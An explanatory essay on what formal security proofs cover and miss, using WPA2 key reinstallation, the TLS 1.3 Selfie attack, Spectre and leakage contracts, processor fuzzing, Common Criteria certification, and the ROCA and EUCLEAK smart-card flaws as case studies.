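*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the original attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption. The only counter it included was the group key's, and it included a claim that this counter always increases, which is false for devices that follow the standard. It also allowed each handshake only to move forward, although the standard lets a client that has installed its keys go back a step if message 3 arrives again. The proof's main conclusions survived despite the false claim about the counter.

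### A model that includes installation

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure, and IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers showed that new variants of the attack bypassed both. They proposed further patches and called for a formal model of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues built one in Tamarin. It has seven state machines, which cover the four-way handshake, the distribution of new group keys and a sleep mode that lets clients save power. Any number of devices can open any number of connections. Messages can wait in a queue, so a device may encrypt a message with a newer key than the one it had when it created the message. The most important addition is a rule that weakens the cryptography:

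If the attacker has two different messages encrypted with the same key *k* and packet number *n*, the attacker learns *k*.

This gives the attacker more than the 2017 attack does, since that attack reveals packets but not the key. A proof that holds against the stronger attacker also covers the weaker one.

The attacker can also obtain shared secrets, for instance by watching someone type a password. For the client, secrecy of the session key then reads as follows:

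If a client has installed a session key *k* derived from the shared secret *p*, and the attacker has not obtained *p*, then the attacker never learns *k*.

The attacker may have every other shared secret on the network. The group key stays secret only if the attacker has none of them, because any member of the group can read broadcast traffic. Cremers and colleagues also proved injective agreement, which means that whenever one party completes a handshake, apparently with another, the other party took part, the two agree on the keys and nonces, and each run on one side corresponds to a unique run on the other.

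The analysis took about 70 lemmas. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, in about two hours on an eight-core machine. Nearly all that time went into two lemmas stating that the client and the access point never reuse a packet number, a property that earlier verification attempts had ignored.

The proofs succeed with two of the patches that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed. A client must not reset the packet counter of a key it is already using, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. Without the first patch, the model allows the 2017 attack. Cremers and colleagues did not settle whether an attacker can still make a client reinstall an old group key and accept old broadcast messages again. They also left out side channels, such as timing leaks in cryptographic code, and mistakes by manufacturers. One such mistake, Kr00k, made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending encrypted data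 after a client was disconnected.

The theorem covers only attackers who have not obtained *p*. In a café that prints its Wi-Fi password on the menu, every customer has *p* and can compute another customer's session key from a recorded handshake. Outsiders may be able to guess the password by recording one handshake and testing guesses on their own computers. At a million guesses per second, trying all 26⁸ passwords of eight lowercase letters takes less than two and a half days. Whether anyone would bother depends on what the network carries, which the model does not include.

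### Proofs written alongside the standard

TLS encrypts most web traffic. Version 1.3 was the first whose designers worked alongside researchers who were proving it secure, whereas WPA2 had been in use for years before anyone modelled it in comparable detail. nadim.computer's *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), by a co-author of one of these analyses, describes what the researchers were trying to rule out. Most of it came from attacks on earlier versions:

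- Logjam exploited weak key exchange, and the designers sharply reduced the choice of algorithms.
- Triple Handshake undermined authentication, and they changed how the two sides authenticate each other.
- SMACK exploited implementations that accepted messages in the wrong order, and they greatly reduced the number of states a connection can be in.

Researchers then verified the new design. Some of their proofs rule out the Logjam and Triple Handshake attacks even when TLS 1.3 runs in parallel with TLS 1.2. The formal analysis directly informed how the design handles weak encryption of the kind behind the POODLE and Lucky13 attacks.

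TLS usually relies on certificates to establish who is who. Two machines can instead use a pre-shared key (PSK) that they agreed on beforehand. If a message passes a check with the PSK, the recipient concludes that the other machine sent it. Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, showed in 2019 that this conclusion can be wrong even if nobody else has the key. Suppose that machines A and B share a PSK, and that A can act as both client and server:

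1. A, as a client, opens a connection to B.
2. The attacker intercepts A's message and sends it back to A.
3. A, as a server, replies with a message that proves knowledge of the PSK.
4. The attacker passes this reply to A's client side, which accepts it. A now believes that it is connected to B.

This violates authentication because B never took part, although the attacker neither learned a key nor broke any cryptography. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a common implementation of TLS.

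The co-author explains how two of his own models missed the attack. One, written for an automatic tool, treated authentication as correct if both ends belonged to the pair that held the PSK, so a client authenticated to itself passed. The other allowed only connections in which one fixed client and one fixed server share a PSK, which included a defence that the standard did not have.

He considers the practical danger very small, because a client that receives its own messages will probably be unable to interpret them and will close the connection. That is plausible for a browser, but Drucker and Gueron had in mind networks of peers that all act as both client and server. Suppose two backup servers, A and B, each hold a copy of a file, and A sends B a command to delete its copy. If the attacker reflects this command back to A, which can process it as both client and server, A deletes its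 own copy and records that B's is gone.

*Guidance for External PSK Usage in TLS* (Housley, 2020) treats Selfie as a special case of a broader attack. If A, B and C all hold the same PSK, an attacker can redirect A's connection from B to C. If C accepts weaker algorithms than B, the attacker can weaken the connection's protection this way. One remedy is to limit each PSK to one client and one server, but the co-author at nadim.computer doubts that anyone could enforce this in real deployments. Drucker and Gueron prefer to include both machines' identities in each session, which requires unique identities that everyone on the network knows.

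### From the protocol to 100,000 lines of code

A protocol's design can be secure even when a program that implements it prints the key to a log file. *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Amazon Web Services, addresses this problem for the Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that many of Amazon's customers run. Part of the agent sets up encrypted remote command-line sessions. The paper proves that the session keys stay secret from a Dolev–Yao attacker and that the two ends satisfy injective agreement.

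They verified only about 1% of the code in detail, in less than three person-months. Automatic tools check that no secret influences anything the rest of the program sends or prints. The tools find the output operations in the code, so nobody has to list them by hand and risk missing one, such as a write to a log file. The result still depends on assumptions such as the absence of undefined behaviour.

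A small example in the paper shows how such a specification handles a stolen key. Alice and Bob have a pre-shared key (PSK) and attach a code computed with it to every message. The researchers prove that every message either of them receives came from Alice or Bob, unless the attacker obtains the PSK. The specification therefore allows for the key being stolen, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about where any message came from, even if it was sent before the theft.

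The example's specification would also allow a reflection attack, in which an attacker returns Alice's message to her, because the message she receives still came from Alice or Bob. This is harmless in a demonstration of a method, but the same wording would be a mistake in a real product if Alice acted on commands. Injective agreement, which the researchers proved for Amazon's program, is stricter because it requires the other party to have taken part.

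### Whether modellers need attackers to show them what matters

These cases suggest that modellers add an operation only after an attacker has shown that it matters. Cremers and colleagues started their work because of the 2017 attack, and the analyses of TLS 1.3 concentrated on attacks that had worked against earlier versions. Yatapanage and Jones similarly complain that researchers in the field commonly use attacks as test cases after the fact. If this is how modellers learn, a specification depends on knowledge of adversaries after all, and a prover without models of people would get that knowledge only after somebody had been attacked.

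Key reinstallation was visible in the standard. Its diagram for the client has an arrow, labelled with the arrival of message 3, leading back from the state in which the keys are installed. Cryptographers already knew that repeating a packet number was dangerous. Vanhoef noticed the problem while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code to check a claim in another paper, when he saw the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program made that call twice. The same reset can happen without an attacker if radio interference destroys message 4, so an engineer who cared only about reliability could have asked Vanhoef's question.

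Selfie was also a known kind of attack. When protocol designers discussed it on a mailing list, one participant, to whom Wong (2019) was replying in *selfie attack*, called the reflection "obvious in a sense" but easy for designers to overlook. In a later exchange with Feng, John Mattsson of Ericsson wrote that such attacks are much older and that lecture notes from 2009 describe one just like it. Modellers left the attack out even though it was in their teaching material, which counts against the idea that they omit attacks for lack of a demonstration.

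Software can also find attacks without being given examples. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* presents Korg, a tool that takes a model of a protocol, the attacker's position and abilities, and a correctness specification, and constructs attacks that violate the specification. The work also found two ambiguities in the published standard for SCTP, a data transport protocol. Each could make the protocol vulnerable to attack, and the chair of the responsible committee confirmed both. Korg needs no model of a human attacker, but it can only use operations that somebody has put into its model.

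Past attacks still help modellers decide which parts of a standard to examine. The Wi-Fi standard has more than 3,000 pages, and in practice a modeller has to leave most of them out. Some of the later attacks were based on sleep mode, which looks relevant only to battery life. A prover with enough computing time might model far more of the standard and depend less on such hints. But the standard does not show that a café gives its password to every customer, or that an administrator has copied one PSK to three servers. Someone who knows these facts about how the network is run has to decide whether the theorem's conditions hold.

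## Constant-time cryptography after Spectre

The proofs about Wi-Fi leave out timing leaks in cryptographic code. Programmers guard against these leaks with a discipline called constant-time programming, which has three rules:

- The program never branches on a secret.
- It never computes a memory address from a secret.
- It never passes a secret to an instruction whose running time depends on the values it works on.

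Branches matter because two paths through a program rarely take the same amount of time. Addresses matter because a processor can read data from its cache in a few cycles but may need hundreds of cycles to read it from main memory. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) gives an example of a variable-time instruction, a multiplication on the Arm Cortex-M3 whose duration depends on the numbers being multiplied. The name "constant-time" is slightly misleading, since a constant-time program may take longer to encrypt a longer message if the length isn't secret.

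The rules can be combined into one equation. Let *L*(*l*, *h*) be the leakage trace of a run with public input *l* and secret input *h*. The trace lists, in order, which way each branch goes, every address the program reads or writes, and the operands of every variable-time instruction. A program is constant-time if

*L*(*l*, *h*) = *L*(*l*, *h*′) for all *l*, *h* and *h*′.

This is noninterference with the leakage trace in place of the output. The crude door opener, which stops at the first wrong byte of an 8-byte code, fails the test. If the guess starts with 5, the trace is longer for a code that starts with 5 than for one that starts with 7. This version passes:

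```
d := 0
for i from 0 to 7
    d := d OR (guess[i] XOR code[i])
return (d = 0)
```

XOR gives zero only if the two bytes are equal, and OR keeps any difference found so far, so *d* ends as zero only if the whole guess is right. The loop always runs eight times and reads the same sixteen addresses in the same order. XOR and OR normally take the same time for all values. The trace is therefore the same for every secret code, so an attacker can no longer find the code one byte at a time.

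*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) surveys tools that check this property automatically. One of them, ct-verif, uses self-composition. HACL\*, a cryptographic library written in F\*, comes with proofs that its source code neither branches on secrets nor uses them as addresses. *When is a Verified Program Secure?*, an essay from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), says the property is now so well established that verification projects often take it as given, and cites the Fiat-Crypto library as an example.

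A proof about source code may not protect the compiled program. The last line of the comparison function is safe if the compiler turns the test into a single instruction, but not if it produces a branch. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes the same problem with C's conditional expression, which chooses between two values. CompCert's original theorem doesn't cover timing, so it allows either translation. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues later proved that a modified CompCert preserves the constant-time property, and Reineke lists several similar results.

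### A leak on a path the program never takes

The Spectre attack showed that even compiled code with a correct constant-time proof can leak secrets. It exploits how fast processors handle branches. If a branch depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues executing based on that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the registers and memory to their earlier state but does not fully restore the caches.

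Here is a simplified version of the usual example:

```
if y < size then
    x := A[y]
    t := B[64 * x]
```

Suppose *A* has 16 public entries, a secret byte with the value 17 lies beyond its end, and an attacker chooses *y* so that *A*[*y*] would be that byte. The check fails, so a processor that runs instructions in order reads neither array. But if the check has succeeded many times before, a modern processor may predict that it will succeed again. It then reads the 17 and, because 64 × 17 = 1,088, reads byte 1,088 of *B*. When the prediction proves wrong, the processor discards *x*, but the part of *B* around byte 1,088 stays in the cache. Caches typically store data in lines of 64 bytes, so each possible value of *x* selects a different line. An attacker who can tell which line has become fast to read learns the secret.

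For this *y*, the leakage trace has a single entry, recording that the branch skipped the body. That entry does not depend on the secret, so the program satisfies the equation. The proof is correct, but *L* describes a processor that never executes instructions speculatively. Murray and Ernst list protection from such effects as a domain hypothesis, whereas Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) remark in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* that people often assume this protection implicitly.

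They also discuss a variant that is closer to cryptographic code, which has to read its keys in order to use them:

```
x := A[y]
if y < size then t := B[64 * x]
```

Now the program itself reads the secret, which the constant-time rules permit. The branch prevents the program from using the secret as an address, but a processor that mispredicts the branch uses the secret as an address anyway.

### Contracts between programs and processors

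A programmer can't tell whether either program is safe without knowing more about the processor. A processor's instruction set manual describes what each instruction computes. Heiser, Murray and Klein point out in *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention* that the manual intentionally leaves out anything to do with timing. A manufacturer can therefore add an optimisation that leaks secrets without violating the manual.

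Guarnieri and colleagues proposed supplementing the manual with a leakage contract, a formal promise about which information a processor may reveal through side channels when it runs a program. The contract's observation clause specifies what each instruction reveals, such as the addresses it reads and writes. Its execution clause specifies which instructions the observation clause applies to. The sequential execution clause includes only instructions on the path the program actually takes. The always-mispredict clause also includes the instructions that would run if the program took the wrong side of every branch for a limited number of steps before going back.

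Write *C*(*p*, *s*) for the contract trace of program *p* started in state *s*, where *s* covers memory and registers. Write *H*(*p*, *s*) for the hardware trace, which is everything the attacker observes on the real processor, such as the state of the caches after each step. A processor satisfies the contract if the following holds for all programs *p* and all states *s* and *s*′:

If *C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s*′), then *H*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *s*′).

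The programmer must show that *C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s*′) whenever *s* and *s*′ differ only in their secrets. Together, the two statements imply that the hardware traces are also equal, so the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. The programmer doesn't need to know how the caches work, and the processor's designers don't need to know which data will be secret.

The following table applies two contracts to the first Spectre example, with a *y* that fails the check. Both contracts use the constant-time observation clause, which reveals branches and addresses.

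| Execution clause | Trace if the secret is 0 | Trace if the secret is 1 | Who has to prevent the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Skip the body | Skip the body | The processor's designers |
| Always-mispredict | Enter the body, read *A*[*y*], read *B*[0], go back, skip the body | Enter the body, read *A*[*y*], read *B*[64], go back, skip the body | The programmer |

Under the sequential contract, the program is secure, and the processor has to keep the cache from revealing the secret. Modern processors that run ahead violate this contract. Guarnieri and colleagues prove that a model of such a processor satisfies the always-mispredict contract, under which the programmer has to prevent the leak. One way is to put a barrier instruction after the branch, which stops the processor from running ahead. Guarnieri and colleagues also checked small x86 programs with an automatic tool. The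 Spectre example failed under the always-mispredict contract and passed once the compiler had inserted barriers. *FSLH* (2025) calls the stricter requirement on programs speculative constant-time, and Reineke's survey includes a 2025 proof about compilers that preserve it.

Guarnieri and colleagues also define a contract for sandboxes, which confine untrusted code, such as a script on a web page, to its own memory. This contract reveals every value that the program reads on its real path, but nothing that the processor reads only by mistake. That is enough for a sandbox, because ordinary bounds checks already keep the script from reading secrets on its real path. It is not enough for cryptography, because an encryption program has to read the key. Some hardware defences proposed after Spectre offer only this guarantee. They delay a read if its address depends on data that the processor loaded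 while running ahead. In the second Spectre example, the program loads the secret before the branch, so these defences don't stop the leak. The choice of defence therefore depends on whether the machine will run untrusted code, handle keys, or both.

The observation clause also involves a choice about how precisely to describe leaks. Reineke describes a toy processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. It satisfies a contract under which every division reveals its divisor, so a program may divide a secret by 7 but not 7 by a secret. It also satisfies a more precise contract, under which a division reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The more precise contract lets programmers divide by a secret known to be at least 2, but it would prevent the manufacturer from later adding a shortcut for division by 2.

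### Testing processors that nobody can inspect

Manufacturers of commercial processors keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't prove that the chips satisfy a contract. They can look for violations, though. A tool called Revizor searches for two states that the contract treats as identical and the hardware doesn't:

1. It generates a random program and random inputs.
2. An emulator computes the contract trace for each input.
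3. The real processor runs the program on each input, and the tool records changes in the cache.
4. If two inputs have the same contract trace but different hardware traces, the tool reports a violation.

*Revizor* (2021) tested an Intel Skylake processor against increasingly permissive contracts. Under a contract that allows no leaks from speculative execution, the tool found a violation within a few minutes, although the processor had been patched. After the researchers allowed leaks from mispredicted branches and switched off one patch, the tool found a leak like Spectre V4, which comes from wrong predictions about addresses. Together, the experiments produced examples of all three types of speculative leak known at the time. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) made the search more efficient, and Reineke credits this work with finding several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD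 processors.

These versions tested only code that ran inside the kernel. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the boundaries between virtual machines, between processes, and between the kernel or host and the programs it runs. Their contract lets a victim reveal only its memory addresses and jump targets. They tested three Intel and three AMD processors with almost 30 million random programs and more than 20 billion measurements over 88 machine-days. Random noise produced only two false alarms.

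The campaign found four new leaks. The most serious, on an AMD Zen 4, lets one virtual machine read another's cached data one bit at a time. Another lets an ordinary program on the same processor recover any bit of roughly the last 32 values written to memory, even if the kernel wrote them. The remaining two reveal system registers that programs aren't supposed to read. They contradict AMD's claim that its processors were immune to this kind of leak, but AMD doesn't plan to fix them because it doesn't consider the registers' contents sensitive. A contract test can't determine whether the contents are sensitive, because that depends on what the owners want to protect.

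The two serious leaks became known as transient scheduler attacks when AMD published them in July 2025. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes new processor microcode that must be combined with operating system updates. Oleksenko and colleagues report the same identifiers for the leaks as AMD's bulletin, and The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) reports AMD's statement that the study uncovered the problem. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7029*, from the server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn, says that AMD discovered several ways to attack after reviewing the study. These accounts are compatible, because Oleksenko and colleagues didn't yet know the cause when they wrote their paper, and Thomas-Krenn's list of affected processors includes Zen 3 models, which they hadn't tested. It seems that random testing found the leaks and AMD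 then worked out the cause and how far the problem extended.

This comes close to discovering leaks without imagining an attacker. Random programs exposed the leaks, and nobody had to think of a way to exploit the scheduler, but people did decide where to look. The configuration file labels one participant as the observer, which amounts to naming the attacker. Each test scenario, such as write-protecting the observer's memory page, came from a class of errors in which at least one leak was already known. The researchers also gave the virtual machines identical memory layouts because an earlier attack, Foreshadow, had exploited confusion between addresses. As with Wi-Fi, knowledge of past attacks narrowed the search, but the test didn't use any knowledge of what attackers want.

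A clean test result is much weaker evidence than a proof. When Oleksenko and colleagues repeated the experiments that had found violations, the tool missed the violation in 4% of the runs. Their study also left out memory shared between programs and attacks in which one program trains the branch predictor to mislead another. In 2026 AMD published two more reports from outside researchers about leaks through competition for resources inside the processor. Both leaks affect every Zen model. AMD (2026) said in the April report, *Mishandling Resource Contention in AMD Processors*, that its existing Spectre advice was still effective. The August notice, *Scheduler-Contention Side Channel on AMD "Zen" Processors* (AMD, 2026), again concerns the scheduler.

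### Proofs for processors with open designs

Researchers can go further when they have the processor's design. Reineke describes LeaVe, a tool that proves contract satisfaction for three small RISC-V processors, DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex. It analyses two copies of the processor, as self-composition does for programs, and searches for facts about the pair that hold at the start and that every clock cycle preserves. The proof is complete if these facts imply that both copies finish each instruction in the same cycle whenever the contract traces agree. The work also separates security from correctness, so if a processor computes the right results, its security proof can refer to the processor's own behaviour instead of the instruction set's definition.

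All three processors run instructions in order. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) also covered a simple out-of-order processor. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) proved that a mathematical model with simple out-of-order execution satisfies a contract under which instructions run in sequence and reveal read addresses and branch outcomes. The proof relies on showing that swapping two instructions that the processor may delay changes neither the program's results nor the leakage the contract allows.

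Other tools test processor designs before manufacture. *AMuLeT* (2025) applies Revizor's method to proposed Spectre defences in a simulator, and *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests open RISC-V designs. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) derives the contract from the design.

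None of these proofs covers the processor in an ordinary laptop. Reineke thinks current methods would probably fail on commercial designs, even if manufacturers applied them in-house, because the designs are too complex. One method, VeloCT, scales to BOOM, a more complex open processor, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secret arguments. It excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data.

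### Leaks that the rules do not list

Since Spectre, researchers have found further effects that make constant-time programs leak. Hertzbleed, for example, exploits the way processors adjust their clock frequency to limit power consumption. Power consumption depends on the data being processed, so two runs with identical leakage traces may proceed at different speeds. A run of a million cycles lasts 250 microseconds at 4 GHz and about 256 at 3.9 GHz. A contract proof could miss this too, because in Reineke's formalisation the attacker receives one observation per clock cycle and the model doesn't include how long a cycle lasts. According to *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, whether programmers should worry about such effects depends on the hardware and the level of security they need.

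Data-dependent prefetchers cause a different problem. A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program requests it. Ordinary prefetchers base their predictions on the addresses a program has used, but some newer ones also read values in memory and load the data at any that look like addresses. Suppose an encryption program stores an intermediate result that looks like an address only if a certain key bit is 1. The program never uses the result as an address, so its leakage trace is the same for both values of the bit. If the bit is 1, the prefetcher may still load the data at that address, and an attacker can then look for the change in the cache. The GoFetch attack exploited this on Apple processors in 2024.

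Apple's M3 also predicts the value that a read will return before memory supplies it. In 2025 an attack called FLOP showed that the processor may then compute with a wrong value and leave traces in the cache. The always-mispredict contract doesn't cover this, because it models mispredicted branches but not mispredicted values.

Processor manufacturers have begun to offer their own timing guarantees. Arm has a setting called Data-Independent Timing (DIT), and Intel has a similar one called Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT). When either is on, the running time of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process. RISC-V's Zkt extension always makes this guarantee for a list of instructions. Under DOIT and Zkt, timing may still depend on other factors, such as addresses.

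It isn't always clear what these settings cover or who can use them. According to *SplittingSecrets* (2026), Arm's standard doesn't make clear whether DIT covers data-dependent prefetchers. In practice, DIT affects the prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2. Intel's DOIT explicitly covers such prefetchers, but only the operating system kernel can enable it, and the researchers knew of no operating system that lets ordinary programs request it. Developers of cryptographic libraries therefore have to rely on whoever runs the Intel machine to enable it. None of these guarantees rules out timing differences from speculative execution, and how to express the guarantees precisely as leakage contracts is an open research question, according to Reineke.

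### Whether the list can be complete

For a small processor with an open design, it can be possible to prove that a contract is complete. LeaVe's proofs cover all the state in the design. If a forgotten buffer affected when instructions finish in a way the contract doesn't allow, the proof would fail, even if nobody had thought of the buffer as a leak. A prover with no model of people could do this. Given the design of a speculative processor, it could also have found Spectre, because a proof of the sequential contract fails at a mispredicted branch. The missing knowledge was about the hardware, and the manufacturers already had the designs.

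The theorem is still about a design, and a chip has properties that the design omits, such as a clock that slows down when the chip uses too much power. Memory outside the processor also adds timing differences. A modeller who knows about Hertzbleed can add clock frequency to the model, but can't tell from the proof whether to add temperature or the chip's age next.

Time protection for seL4 raises the same question about components rather than observations. Heiser and colleagues have to assume that the mechanisms that divide and reset the processor's internal state cover everything that affects running time.

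For commercial processors, the remaining option is to measure execution time. *SILENT* (2025) argues that programmers should time their finished code and test statistically whether the timing depends on secrets, because it may be affected by unknown factors. Such a test can detect an effect that no model includes, if the effect is large enough and occurs on the tested machine. The result may not hold for the next processor, whose designers may have added an undocumented predictor.

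## Smart cards and separation kernels under Common Criteria

Before a bank card or passport chip goes on sale, an independent laboratory has usually spent a long time measuring and attacking it under the rules of Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. The manufacturer submits the product with a written threat model, which describes what the product protects and against whom. Common Criteria requires this document for certification, whereas seL4's developers wrote theirs by choice. The laboratory examines the product and the threat model, and a government body such as BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, issues a certificate. Ukrop (2025) counts 6,446 certificates.

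Under the standard wording in BSI (2024), the certificate is neither an endorsement of the product nor a warranty, so it guarantees less than buyers may think.

### A threat model that the rules require

The manufacturer's account is called a security target. It often follows a protection profile, which is a template for a whole class of products. For example, BSI (2024) certified a family of security controllers from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure chips, against a 2014 profile for such chips. Shortened and in plain words, a target based on this profile contains the following:

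- Assets. The chip protects its users' data, such as private keys, and the software stored on it.
- Threats. One is that an attacker exploits information that leaks from the chip during normal use to learn confidential data. Others include probing the circuits, disturbing the chip with unusual voltages or temperatures, and predicting its random numbers.
- Assumptions. Whoever writes the software for the chip treats users' data as the application requires.
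- Organisational policies. The manufacturer gives every chip a unique identification.
- Objectives. Each threat has a matching objective, for example that the chip limits what its power consumption and timing reveal.
- Functional requirements. These restate the objectives in the standard's own vocabulary, for example that the chip protects data from disclosure while it moves between the chip's parts.

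The seL4 proofs assume that voltage drops don't occur and put timing out of scope. This profile lists both as threats because strangers have physical possession of a smart card while it is in use. Writing the list required a lot of physical knowledge, but none of the threats depend on why someone would attack a chip.

The manufacturer also chooses an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more evidence but not more security features. Under version 3.1 of the standard, which applied to most of the chips discussed here, formal methods become compulsory at EAL6. The manufacturer must write the main security rules as a mathematical model, prove that the modelled system can't break them, and show that the model agrees with the description of the product's interfaces. EAL7 adds a formal description of the interfaces and of the high-level design. Murray and colleagues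 point out that even the highest levels do not require a proof about the code.

Jaeger and Hardin, in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, point out that a formal policy may contradict itself, for instance by requiring a number to be both 0 and 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the developer can prove anything, and some tools will report that the specification is 100% proven. No system can satisfy such a policy, so a formally derived implementation would expose the problem, but some assurance levels require a formal policy without one.

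They also consider a malicious developer, which safety engineers rarely have to do. Suppose the specification of an airlock says that its two doors are never open together. In the formal method they use, this rule has to hold before and after each operation but not during it. A developer could therefore write an operation that opens door 1, opens door 2 if some obscure condition holds, waits, and locks door 2 again. The proof would still succeed, even though an intruder would have time to walk through. A customer who took "never" literally would miss this possibility unless they knew how the method defines the word.

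### ROCA

In 2017 researchers found that millions of certified chips had been generating weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA private key consists of two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and the public key contains their product *N*. Anyone who can recover *p* and *q* from *N* can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them for ordinary keys that are long enough.

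Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that Infineon's library built every prime in the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes, or up to 225 of them for the longest keys, and only *k* and *a* vary. The library probably did this to save time, because searching for primes at random is slow on a small chip. For a 512-bit key, *p* has 256 bits, but *k* has only 37 and *a* only 62. The library therefore chose from about 2⁹⁹ possibilities instead of about 2²⁵⁶.

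Trying 2⁹⁹ possibilities is still far beyond any computer. But a method Coppersmith published in 1996 can reconstruct a prime from about half its bits. A correct guess of *a* gives the remainder of *p* divided by *M*, which works as well as knowing those bits. The researchers also noticed that they could replace *M* with a smaller divisor of *M*, which leaves far fewer guesses. According to Ansper (2017), each guess takes about 200 milliseconds for a 2048-bit key. The whole search needs 140 CPU-years, which at that speed is about 22 billion guesses.

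Nemec and colleagues estimated what this would cost on rented computers:

| Key length | Longest search on one processor core | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | 6 cents |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | 76 dollars |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | 40,305 dollars |
| 4096 bits | 1.28 billion years | 366 billion dollars |

On average a search costs half as much, and an attacker can divide it among thousands of computers. The attacker needs only the public key, not access to the chip. The library dates from 2012 at the latest, so the flaw existed for at least five years. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 71,417 had identity cards with vulnerable keys, all of them 2048 bits long. At an average of 20,000 dollars per key, forging the signatures of 100,000 citizens would cost 2 billion dollars, but forging one company director's signature might well be worth the money. The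 government had to judge who might have an incentive to pay that much.

Matyas (2024) reports that ROCA affected more than 50 certified products and was not unusual in affecting so many. Manufacturers often build one certified product on top of another, so a flaw in one chip spreads to many certificates. *sec-certs* (2023), by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, found it hard to tell which products such a flaw affects, because the certification documents are long, unstructured texts. The documents can still contain this information, as in a 2013 certificate, shown in Janovsky's slides, that lists the version number of the vulnerable RSA library.

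Ansper attributes the failure to the scope of certification. Evaluators confirm that a product implements certain functions as specified, and nobody knew of a weakness in fast prime generation when they examined these chips. A proof of functional correctness would not have caught the weak keys either, since *p* and *q* were prime, had the right length and worked. The protection profile lists predictable random numbers as a threat, but Infineon's generator was fine. Randomness was lost afterwards, when the library turned the random numbers into primes.

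A specification could have required the keys to look like randomly chosen ones, and a simple test would have shown that they did not. When divided by 11, 65537 leaves remainder 10, and its powers alternate between remainders 10 and 1. Because *M* is a multiple of 11, every prime from the library also leaves remainder 1 or 10, and so does every product *N*. Ordinary keys leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often. The chance that twenty ordinary keys all leave 1 or 10 is one in 95 trillion, so a tester could have detected the pattern with twenty public keys and a calculator that handles long numbers.

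Nemec and colleagues started from such statistics, without the library's source or compiled code. They write that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification. Thomas Roche, in the paper on EUCLEAK, the other failure of Infineon's chips, states that evaluators do see the source code. Both may be right if the laboratory that evaluates the chip sees the source but those that evaluate products built on the chip do not. Someone with no knowledge of attackers could have noticed the pattern, but recognising that it was dangerous required a cryptographer who knew Coppersmith's method.

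### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed how to copy the private key out of a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they sign in. Its Infineon chip signs messages with ECDSA, a signature method that needs a fresh random number *k* each time. With *d* as the private key, *h* as a digest of the message and *n* as a public constant, a signature consists of a number *r*, computed from *k*, and

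*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*.

Everything except *k* and *d* is public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore solve the equation for *d*.

The chip has to compute *k*⁻¹, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *n*. Infineon used Euclid's algorithm, which repeats a division with remainder until the remainder is zero, and the number of repetitions depends on the input. With *n* = 13, for example, inverting 5 takes four divisions and inverting 6 takes two. The constant-time rules forbid such a loop if its input is secret. To protect *k*, Infineon first multiplied it by a random 32-bit number, so that the loop worked on a disguised value. Roche reconstructed the disguised value from the timing of the individual steps. That left about 4.3 billion possible multipliers, few enough for a computer to search.

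The attacker needs the device for a few minutes. They open its plastic case, hold an electromagnetic probe near the chip and record its emissions while it signs. Roche's equipment cost about 10,000 euros, including the computer. He also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about 30,000 euros, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, but he expects better software could do it in less than an hour. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker has to steal that too. To avoid suspicion, they must also put the device back in a convincing case, which Roche didn't attempt.

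Finding the attack was much harder and took two years, with long breaks. At one point Roche gave up on the project. A YubiKey doesn't let its owner choose or see the private key, so he practised on a cheap, publicly available programmable smart card with a closely related chip.

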